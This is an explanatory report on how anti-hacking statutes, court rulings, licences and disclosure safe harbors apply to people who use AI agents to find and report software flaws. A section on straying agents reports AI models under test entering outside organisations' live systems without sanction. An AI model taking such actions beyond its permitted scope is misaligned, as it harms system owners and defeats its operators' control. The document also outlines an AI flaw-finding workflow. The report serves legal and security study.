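# Anti-hacking laws, vendor liability and the use of AI to find and report software flaws

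## How software flaws are found and reported, and where the law enters

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program's code or configuration that lets someone do things the owner never intended, such as crashing a machine or reading another person's files. A well-written database, for example, has a vulnerability if an administrator leaves it open to the whole internet. The vendor is the company or project that makes the software and can repair it. The operator is the organisation that runs it on a live system. The two are often separate, as when a hospital runs a patient portal that a software company wrote.

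Vendors employ people to look for flaws, but many flaws are found by outside finders, meaning people or organisations that search software or systems they neither make nor run. These include academics, consultants and hobbyists. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and with counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises vendors to seek this help because their own teams may miss some flaws.

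AI systems can now do much of the searching for software flaws. This has made an old dispute more important. The dispute is about whether outsiders are kept from protecting software they don't own by computer crime statutes, contract terms and the fact that vendors rarely pay for breaches.

### The life of a flaw

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a sequence of discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public notice and installation of the fix. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, entered this process in 2026.

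*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic made the model and employs the researchers. Computers that exchange data over the internet give each byte they send a number. Since 1998 OpenBSD has let the receiving machine report which ranges of bytes have arrived, while the sending machine keeps a list of the gaps. When a report came in, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could therefore name a start about two billion positions away, far enough to overflow the arithmetic that compared positions. The system then treated the start as both before the gap and beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted entry,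 and crashed.

A vendor can do little with a suspicion about a line of code, so finders supply a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the flaw, along with steps for reproducing it. The proof of concept for the OpenBSD flaw causes a crash.

Most of the field's customs concern the next step, reporting the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Secrecy gives the vendor time to repair the software before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline keeps the vendor from ignoring the report. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* encourages this model for most open-source projects. People still disagree about how long the deadline should be, because secrecy protects nobody once someone else has found the same flaw.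 Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, on the ground that different AI models increasingly find the same bugs.

A vendor that wants reports publishes a disclosure policy stating which systems outsiders may test, by what methods, and where to send what they find. Some vendors also pay for valid reports through what is known as a bug bounty. The income is uncertain. Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* quotes a critic who calls it "speculative labour", and reports that most researchers struggle to live on it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* notes to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, that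 a finder may have reasons not to report a flaw, sometimes including money. If a vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, such as CISA or another country's incident response team, which passes the report on and can manage cases that involve several vendors.

The vendor has to triage the report, which means determining whether the flaw is real, new and serious. This takes skilled people's time whether or not the report is sound. If it is, the vendor's developers write a patch and, in good practice, let the finder check it. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that lets vendors, operators and governments know they are discussing the same flaw.

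CISA discourages "silent fixes", in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because far fewer operators then install the new version. But a detailed public account also helps attackers target machines that still run the old one. Anthropic therefore withholds full technical details for 45 days after a patch appears, a wait that will also fall to 30. Even when a patch is announced, only the operator can install it. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that many systems cannot take patches and many others never get them.

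### How an AI system searches

An AI system that looks for flaws repeatedly guesses and tests. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and in effect asked a model to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants scores 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet might score 5. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files so that they would not all find the same bug. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and ran the program to check, adding debugging code when useful and trying again when a guess failed. It then either stated that it had found nothing or wrote a report with a working demonstration of the bug. Another copy read the report and judged whether the bug was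 real and worth attention.

The loop can also include repair. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series, an Anthropic engineer described a six-step version that starts with a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) and ends with a patch.

All of this depends on cheap repetition. Carlini and colleagues ran their setup a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand. It also depends on having some way to tell a real flaw from an imagined one. This is easy for errors in how a program handles memory, because a standard tool detects them automatically. When an earlier model sent the Firefox browser's developers 112 reports, all of them were genuine. Other flaws have no such automatic check. A portal that shows one patient another patient's records keeps running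 normally, and only someone who knows who should see which records can tell that anything is wrong.

Without source code, the model can work from the compiled program or probe a running system by sending it requests and studying the replies. The loop stays the same, but each test of a running system acts on a computer that may belong to someone else. Carlini and colleagues examined closed-source software offline and kept to the terms of the relevant bug bounty.

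### One finder and three targets

Suppose an outside finder wants to use an AI agent to look for flaws in an open-source library, the locked firmware of a home router, and a hospital's live patient portal.

The library is the easy case because its developers publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. The finder can download it, run the agent on a personal machine, and crash the program as often as necessary. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024), which covers US law, explains that research confined to one's own devices generally does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. The finder reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, who may be volunteers.

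The router also belongs to the finder, who bought it in a shop. But the maker has encrypted the firmware, the software built into the device, and the agent cannot study the code until the finder breaks the encryption. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans breaking encryption and other technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, subject to exemptions. The maker's licence may separately forbid taking the software apart. It can also be hard to tell where the device ends. If the router exchanges data with the maker's servers, an agent that follows the connection is testing the maker's computers, which the finder does not own.

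A finder who tests the portal is on somebody else's computer from the first request, and that computer holds other people's medical records. Most anti-hacking statutes, including the CFAA and the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, depend on authorization, which means permission to access a computer. A finder who happens to be a patient has a login, but only for one record. An agent's thousand attempts, which cost only money on the finder's own machine, could slow or break a service that patients need when made on the hospital's. Proving that one patient can read another's file may also mean reading one. A hospital has good reason to fear these harms even when the finder means well. CISA lists copying data, repeated access and denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops responding) among the activities that a disclosure policy may prohibit, and advises vendors to limit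 finders to the least exploitation that will confirm the flaw.

A hospital can remove much of the legal doubt with a researcher safe harbor, a promise in its disclosure policy not to pursue people who test in good faith. Under CISA's model wording, if a researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, the organisation will consider the research authorized, take no legal action over it, and make the authorization known if a third party sues. If the hospital has no policy, the researcher has to ask for permission, refrain from testing, or accept the legal risk.

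Park and Albert observe that legal risk often comes from the mundane details of a project rather than its inventive parts. That fits these targets, because the agent's reasoning could be much the same for all of them, while the legal position depends on whose machine it is testing, whether there is a digital lock to break, and what the finder has agreed to.

### The claim and what would test it

Several critics think the law discourages this kind of work, and between them they give three reasons. First, statutes deter finders. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, from disclose.io, a nonprofit that drafts standard disclosure terms, argues that most anti-hacking laws predate the idea of hacking for good and end up suppressing good-faith research. Second, vendors' contracts may forbid testing and, in some cases, repair. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, argues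 that licence agreements would have to change before AI agents could patch commercial software for the people who run it. Third, on this view, vendors who do not pay for breaches have little reason to welcome reports or fix flaws. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* combines this with the complaint about statutes, arguing that copyright law, including section 1201, lets vendors shut researchers out and that vendors have too little incentive to care about security testing. Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, repeats a protest from 2003 that the network's owner bears the whole cost of an attack.

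Legal texts and rulings that make no exception for good faith, or cases against finders who meant well, could support the claim about statutes. Testimony from finders who dropped a project or kept quiet about a flaw for fear of the law would be more direct evidence. A rise in reports after a country protects its researchers would be better still, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Evidence against the claim would include finders who hold back for other reasons, such as poor pay or vendors who never reply, and heavy reporting in places that have not reformed their statutes. A shortage of court cases is weak evidence either way. Park and Albert note that companies often decide a lawsuit is not worth the expense or the damage to their reputation, but also that universities and other employers tend to avoid risk even where a practice is common and probably legal. So few cases might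 mean that the legal threat is empty, or that it deters almost everyone from work that could lead to a case.

Anyone can read the contracts, so the claim about them can be tested partly by counting their terms. Bans on testing or reverse engineering support the claim, especially if vendors enforce them. Policies that invite testing and terms that make an exception for security research count against it. Which systems a policy covers matters as much as its wording, since a generous policy at a large software company doesn't help someone looking for flaws in a hospital's systems.

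The part about incentives is the hardest to test, because a slow repair has many possible causes. If vendors began to fix flaws faster once courts or legislators made them pay, that would be good evidence for it. Vendors who repair promptly without such pressure are evidence against it. Schneier cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's model on its own browser and fixed the 271 flaws it found. Raw repair rates can mislead, because a low rate may not reflect indifference. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a law firm's memorandum by Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), reports that only 97 of an estimated 6,202 serious flaws the same model had identified in open-source software had confirmed fixes by 22 May 2026. Many maintainers may not yet have heard about their flaws, since Anthropic has people check the most serious findings before it reports them. Others may have heard but lacked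 the time to respond, and a threat of liability would not give volunteers more time.

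## What anti-hacking statutes and courts forbid

In the United States, the complaint about statutes mostly concerns the CFAA, which Congress enacted in 1984 and last amended in 2020. Its broadest offence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That phrase covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers abroad. Riana Pfefferkorn, then a research scholar at Stanford, writes in *Shooting the Messenger* (2022), a law review article on the CFAA and security research, that in practice the phrase means any device that can connect to the internet, and that merely viewing information counts as obtaining it.

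The offence doesn't require any harm, and a good motive is no defence. A finder who opens one record to prove that a flaw exists, and reports it the same day, has met every element of the offence if the access was unauthorized. Congress wrote an exception for the lawful work of police and intelligence agencies but none for security research. Motive does affect the maximum sentence, which for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the offender acted for private financial gain. A prosecutor could argue that a finder hoping for a bug bounty acted for financial gain.

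Attempts are crimes too, so a finder can be prosecuted even if the test failed. Extortion is a separate offence, and it includes demanding money under threat of exposing information taken without authorization. Asking a company whether it rewards reports is ordinary practice, but offering to keep quiet about its customers' data in return for money could be a felony.

### Damage and the state of mind it requires

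Testing can damage systems, and the CFAA deals with damage separately. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so crashing a server or altering a file counts. The three damage offences differ mainly in the mental state they require.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind about the harm | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
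| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access, without authorization or exceeding it | No harm needed | 1 year, or 5 with an aggravating factor such as financial gain |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intended the damage | 10 years if a listed harm results, otherwise 1 (more for serious injury or death) |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization | Reckless about the damage | 5 years if a listed harm results, otherwise 1 |
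| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization | None needed | 1 year |

Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The listed harms include at least $5,000 of loss in a year, damage to ten or more protected computers in a year, a threat to public health or safety, and actual or potential impairment of someone's medical care.

Anyone who intentionally enters a system without authorization is therefore liable for damage there even after taking care to avoid it. But the offences of reckless damage and of damage and loss mention only access "without authorization", not exceeding authorized access, so they seem to leave out someone who is allowed on the system but goes beyond what they are permitted to do, such as a patient with a login to a hospital portal.

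### The right to sue, and the cost of a repair

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation may also sue for compensation or a court order, usually within two years, if the conduct involved one of the listed harms other than damage to ten or more computers. Plaintiffs most often rely on the $5,000 loss threshold. The same subsection rules out CFAA suits over the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. A vendor may therefore be able to sue someone who exposes flaws in a badly built product, but the product's customers can't use the CFAA to sue the vendor for building it badly.

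The definition of loss covers any reasonable cost to any victim, including the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Pfefferkorn argues that this lets a vendor charge the person who finds a flaw for the vendor's own repairs. Suppose someone finds a flaw in an online service and reports it without altering anything. The vendor pays engineers to investigate and write a patch. Courts count employees' time, so the cost can soon pass $5,000, which gives the vendor grounds to sue. If the vendor's own staff had found the flaw, it would have paid for the same work itself. Pfefferkorn borrows a comparison from a *Harvard Law Review* note, in which someone walks through a doorway that has no lock, tells the owner, and has to pay for the lock.

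Courts disagree about how broadly to define loss. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, limits it to harms caused by the intrusion itself. The Fourth Circuit has called the definition broadly worded, and a trial court there let a plaintiff count the cost of a separate lawsuit to identify who had opened its files. In 2021 the Supreme Court wrote that the definition focuses on technological harms, but Pfefferkorn found that lower courts followed this only where their own precedents already supported that reading. She believes repair costs qualify even in courts that read the term narrowly.

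A finder can argue that the cost of a patch does not count as loss, because the definition refers to restoring a system to its condition before the offence, and a patch leaves it in better condition. The vendor could answer that a patch is a cost of "responding", which is a broader term. The $5,000 threshold matters only if the vendor can also show unauthorized access, so the argument is mainly a risk for people who test live services, not for those who test copies on their own machines. Pfefferkorn would amend the CFAA so that repair costs alone could not meet the threshold, and would make plaintiffs who fall short of it pay the other side's legal fees.

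### Where authorization begins and ends

These offences depend largely on authorization, which Congress didn't define. The Supreme Court addressed part of its meaning in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used a valid login to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database for money, although department policy allowed searches only for police work. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, the Court held six to three that a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for a forbidden one. A person exceeds authorized access by using legitimate access to a computer to reach a folder, database or other part of the system that is closed to them.

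Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. The government's reading would have made every breach of a computer-use policy a crime. According to *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, by the law firm Akin Gump, the government pointed to the Justice Department's charging policy as a check on prosecutors, but the majority found that inadequate.

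The decision protects some security research, but not as much as a technology trade association's policy site implied with its headline, *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Someone who uses an ordinary account to look for flaws, in parts of a service the account is meant to reach, is now in a much better legal position, because an unwelcome purpose no longer makes the access a crime. But the Court expressly left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract term is enough.

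Lower courts have mostly leaned towards using technical barriers to decide whether access is unauthorized. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access without authorization, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that two employees who had shared a spreadsheet of passwords broke workplace policy but did not violate the CFAA. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in March 2026, according to Mealey's.

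Older Ninth Circuit law is harsher on people whom a site's owner has told to stay out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) as holding that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have given that party their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access. A finder who receives such a letter should treat it as much more serious than a clause in the website's terms.

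The timing of permission matters too. In 2016 hackers used stolen credentials to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's storage. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign an agreement describing the intrusion as research under its bug bounty program. A jury later convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had authorized the access retroactively, so there had been no felony to conceal. Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Sullivan*, rejected this argument because courts must judge authorization at the moment of access. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex.

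A finder who probes a system without permission has still broken the law even if the owner thanks them afterwards and prosecution becomes unlikely. The rule also protects finders, because a company can't retroactively withdraw permission and make a past test a crime. McKeown observed that uncertainty about retroactive withdrawal could drive people away from bug bounties. Letting companies forgive intrusions later could also encourage thieves to steal data and demand immunity as part of the ransom.

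In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize access in advance. It didn't need to decide, because nobody claimed that Uber's intruders had prior permission. CISA's model policy tells researchers that the organisation will consider good-faith research authorized. That promise depends on a sensible reading of the law that the Ninth Circuit has not yet confirmed.

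### Digital locks, British law and the states

Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits people from circumventing (breaking or bypassing) the locks that control access to copyrighted works, even on devices they bought. It also forbids making or distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention. Copyright owners can sue, and willful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain are crimes.

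Courts disagree on whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to be unlawful. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 case about garage-door openers, but the Ninth Circuit did not in a 2010 case about software that played a video game automatically. A finder who decrypts code to study it, and copies nothing unlawfully, would have a better defence under the Federal Circuit's rule. An exemption for good-faith security research, which regulators must renew every three years, covers circumvention itself but not making or distributing tools for it.

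The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* sets out five offences in sections 1 to 3A. Section 1 covers causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, when the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The person need not succeed or have a particular computer in mind. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who has that right. Section 2 raises the penalty if the person intends to commit a further offence, such as fraud.

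Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether the act will do so. Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Section 3A, on tools, forbids making or supplying an article intending that someone will use it in one of the access or damage offences, and supplying one believing that such use is likely.

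The Act contains no public-interest defence. A finder who knew the access was unauthorised can be convicted even if it protected thousands of patients, though a judge might consider that in sentencing. The House of Lords also ruled in 1999, in an extradition case involving an American Express employee, that permission to open some customers' accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind.

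Every US state also has a computer crime law. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is broader than the CFAA. The California law also lets victims sue without meeting the federal $5,000 minimum. The US Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith research does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

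### The rules applied to the three targets

The law barely restricts a finder who tests the open-source library on a personal machine. The maintainers can't sue under the CFAA to recover their repair costs, because the finder hasn't violated it. The main legal risk comes later, under British law. A finder who publishes a working exploit, believing that criminals are likely to use it, could commit the section 3A offence even if the purpose was to warn users. Sending the exploit privately to the maintainers carries much less risk.

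With the router, the main obstacle is section 1201. If the research exemption applies, the finder may decrypt and study the firmware, but publishing the agent's decryption script could still fall under the ban on tools. Sending the maker's server a request that any router of that model would send is arguably authorized access, because the maker built the server to answer it. If the agent alters the request and gets back another customer's settings, the finder has probably entered an area that was off limits.

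A finder with no account who gets past a hospital portal's login page has committed the standard anti-hacking violation, unauthorised access. A patient who logs in and looks for flaws in the pages showing their own record can use *Van Buren* as a defence, at least under federal criminal law.

Suppose the patient's agent changes a number in a request and the portal sends back a stranger's file. The hospital never meant to show the file, which suggests that the access was unauthorised. But the flaw is the absence of any technical barrier, so a court that recognised only such barriers might find that the access was authorised. In the UK, the 1999 ruling points towards an offence, provided the patient knew that the stranger's file was off limits, as a tester checking whether strangers' files are visible plainly does.

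American courts have come close once to deciding whether using a script to guess identifiers and collect data violates anti-hacking law. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate found that an AT&T server would return a customer's email address to anyone who supplied the right device number. Their script guessed numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses, which Auernheimer passed to a news site instead of reporting the flaw to AT&T. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, but the Third Circuit overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. In a footnote about New Jersey's statute, the judges remarked, without ruling on the point, that the government had not shown that the script got past a password or any other barrier in the code.

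If an AI agent's repeated requests slow a hospital's portal and delay someone's treatment, the finder may have caused one of the harms listed in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The hospital could then sue without proving $5,000 of loss, and a prosecutor who proved recklessness and access without authorization could seek up to five years in prison. Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act would apply to a finder who knowingly ran an unauthorized test despite the risk of impairing the service.

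### When an agent does the accessing

An AI agent makes many of these choices itself. The first appellate ruling on who is legally responsible came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can act on websites for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next. The user's own browser then exchanges data with the website. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025.

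In March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stands while a case proceeds. It reasoned that Amazon had refused permission and that the customers' consent made no difference, as the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the order without deciding whether Amazon's refusal counted. In its reading, the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and Perplexity's assistant is a tool. Since Perplexity's servers also never communicated with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had assumed that access occurred and mainly addressed authorization.

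The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant, so its actions belonged to Perplexity. In its petition for rehearing, Amazon added that the ruling weakened owners' control over the terms on which AI agents enter secure systems. The court left its decision in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling is narrow because it concerns Amazon's chance of winning on the facts of one product. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court also left tort claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms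 of service.

The decision makes the finder the likely defendant in security research cases. If the user of a tool is the one who accesses the website, then a finder who points an agent at a hospital portal has accessed the portal. Disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026), draws this conclusion and warns that "the tool does not launder your authorization problems" and that the toolmaker won't absorb the user's liability. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, has a similar worry about ordinary users. If Perplexity isn't liable, Amazon might pursue Perplexity's customers.

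Who counts as accessing a website may depend on how the agent is built. Ropes & Gray notes that the court might have ruled differently if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly. A finder who runs an agent on a laptop resembles the user of Perplexity's Comet browser. An agent that tests websites from its developer's servers is harder to classify, and both the developer and the finder might count as accessing the target.

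The CFAA's access offence requires intentional access. The Justice Department's published policy also requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Derek Johnson, 2026). The UK's section 1 likewise requires knowledge. A finder who tells an agent to test one server, and whose agent also accesses a second, has a strong argument that the second access was unintentional. The argument fails once the finder sees in the log what has happened and lets the agent continue. It is also weak for a finder who told the agent to get into a company by any route it could find, since that instruction covered whatever route it took.

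### Straying agents and recklessness

Events in the summer of 2026 forced lawyers to seriously consider AI agents that stray into outside systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. Johnson writes that nobody at the AI companies had directed the agents to hack their victims.

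Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, thought the existing statute was a poor fit and told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge". The companies would argue that they never meant to enter anyone's systems.

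Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that the offence of reckless damage could apply to a company that deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards, gives it the task of exploiting flaws and leaves it some connection to outside networks, because the company may be disregarding a known risk. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him.

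Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, recklessness describes a person's attitude to the damage, but the access itself must still be intentional and without authorization. Robert Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and misjudged only how much harm it would do. A company that believed its test of an AI agent was sealed off never intended to enter anyone else's computer. *Morris* therefore supports holding people responsible when an agent they sent into a system does more damage there than they expected, but it gives much less support for treating an agent's unplanned escape as its operator's intentional access.

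The other precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which owners alleged that a remote software update had damaged their cars. The trial court let the CFAA claim go forward, but the precedent has a similar limit because Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars.

Repeated incidents could make intention easier to prove. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several such hacks a company could no longer say it hadn't known its products could do this. That knowledge is persuasive evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of intention, because knowing that something may happen is different from setting out to do it. A court might infer intention if a company went on running the same test in the same way while its agents kept entering other people's systems.

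A June 2026 executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. It made prosecution more likely without changing what prosecutors have to prove.

The same reasoning applies to an individual finder. Suppose the hospital's policy permits tests of its portal, and the agent follows a link to a server run by an outside laboratory. The policy doesn't cover that server, so the access is unauthorized, but the finder didn't intend it. Under the text of the CFAA, this is probably not an offence, even if the finder was careless. The laboratory could still sue in tort, for instance for negligence if the agent caused damage. A finder who had removed the limits on which addresses the agent could contact, or had seen it leave the permitted systems before, would be in a worse position.

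Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment and approvals behind every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. This is sound advice for anyone who acts on the analysis, but the same record would hurt someone who noted a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

Statutes and rulings show the legal risks of testing a system, but not how finders respond to them. No defendant in these leading cases was a researcher who had privately reported a flaw to its owner. Van Buren sold information, Uber's intruders took money to delete stolen data, Auernheimer went to a news site, and Perplexity wanted to help people shop. Lawyers therefore have to infer the position of good-faith finders from arguments and footnotes in other people's cases. Pfefferkorn writes that the threat of liability chills research, which is plausible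 given this uncertainty. But a finder may not know about the threat, or may test anyway, so evidence of a chill has to come from finders themselves.

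## What contracts and disclosure programs allow

Contracts can give a finder less or more freedom than the anti-hacking statutes do. A licence may forbid people to take apart a router they own, while a disclosure policy may let a stranger test a hospital's live portal. Most of these documents are public, so their terms are easier to study than the deterrent effect of a criminal statute.

### What licences and website terms forbid

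Park and Albert describe three types of contract that security researchers might break. End-user licence agreements come with software, terms of service come with websites and online accounts, and non-disclosure agreements often come with access to private code.

Many licences ban reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product works by studying it. Park and Albert expect courts to read these bans broadly, as covering any analysis meant to improve someone's understanding of the product. That reading would cover most of what an AI agent does with a compiled program. Website terms can ban testing too. Marathon Petroleum's terms forbid attempts to probe, scan or test the vulnerability of any system, and the company warns that it will cooperate with law enforcement. Some database licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent, which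 could affect a finder who publishes a comparison of how well several products withstood the same agent.

A contract binds only people who have agreed to it. Park and Albert give the example of a home security system whose service contract forbids testing. Someone who tests a friend's system hasn't agreed to that contract and can't be liable for breaking it, but might be liable after installing the company's software and clicking "I agree". Courts are less willing to enforce take-it-or-leave-it terms than agreements that people enter deliberately. Website terms generally don't bind a visitor who had no real notice of them, though someone who opened an account will find it harder to argue that they had no notice. An AI agent can weaken its user's position, because it may open an account or install a package and accept terms that the user never sees. A court would probably treat the acceptance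 as the user's own, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the user of Perplexity's assistant as the person who accessed Amazon.

Since *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is generally not a federal crime by itself, so the usual consequences are civil. The company can claim damages, but Park and Albert expect a court to limit these to the value of the contract, which for a home router is small. Having the licence revoked may matter more, because someone who keeps using the software afterwards may face a copyright claim, although copyright law may excuse use limited to security research.

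Companies that discover a breach of their terms more often close the account or block the user than sue, but doing so can make the CFAA relevant again. A patient who breaks a hospital portal's terms while logged in has breached a contract, and if the hospital closes the account and the patient finds a way back in, that is probably access without authorization. A company may still sue, and accept a loss in court, to deter other finders or keep an embarrassing flaw out of the news.

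Vendors have legitimate reasons for some of these bans, such as stopping competitors from copying a product, but they can protect themselves without blocking people who look for flaws. HackerOne runs a platform through which companies receive flaw reports and pay bounties. Its *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid users to reverse engineer the platform, interfere with it or bypass its access controls, but one sentence exempts good-faith security research from all three bans.

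### What a safe harbor promises, and whom it binds

A disclosure policy can permit security research by contract, but Park and Albert warn that a company with a bug bounty can still sue over the research unless it has also promised not to.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers researchers one of the fuller promises of legal protection. In its *Rules of Engagement*, the company treats research that follows its policy as authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and state computer crime laws. It also says it will not sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of the policy, and it makes a limited exception to any site policies that the research would break.

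Authorizing research protects a finder more than promising not to sue. A company that only makes the promise gives up its own claim, but the access may still be unauthorized. Prosecutors are not parties to the contract, so they can bring charges in either case. But they would struggle to prove a CFAA access offence if the owner gave permission beforehand, assuming courts accept that a bug bounty can give that permission.

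A company cannot waive rights that belong to someone else. Suppose a hospital authorizes tests of its portal, which runs on a cloud company's servers and uses software licensed from a vendor. The cloud company could still object to what the AI agent did to its machines, and the vendor could still sue over the bypassing of a digital lock on its code. At most, the hospital can make it known that the finder followed its policy.

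GitHub tries to limit this problem in two ways. It warns finders not to test some sites on its subdomains because other companies run them, which matters for an AI agent that follows links. It also won't share details of a report with an affected third party, even with the finder's identity removed, until that party commits not to take legal action against the finder.

The value of a promise also depends on who decides whether the finder kept to the rules. Under Disney's policy, Disney alone decides. HackerOne argues that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and shouldn't be able to withdraw protection afterwards or tie it to terms the finder accepts only when submitting a report. HackerOne's standard wording, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, is now the default for new programs on its platform.

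### How many large companies make the promise

Disclose.io's *Framework — Maturity (diostatus)* ranks disclosure policies on a six-level scale. In June 2026, a public grading applied the scale to the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue. The table shows the counts as of 21 June.

| Level | What the company offers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No way to report a flaw | 28 |
| 1 | A contact address only | 12 |
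| 2 | A published policy without legal protection | 26 |
| 3 | A promise not to take legal action | 25 |
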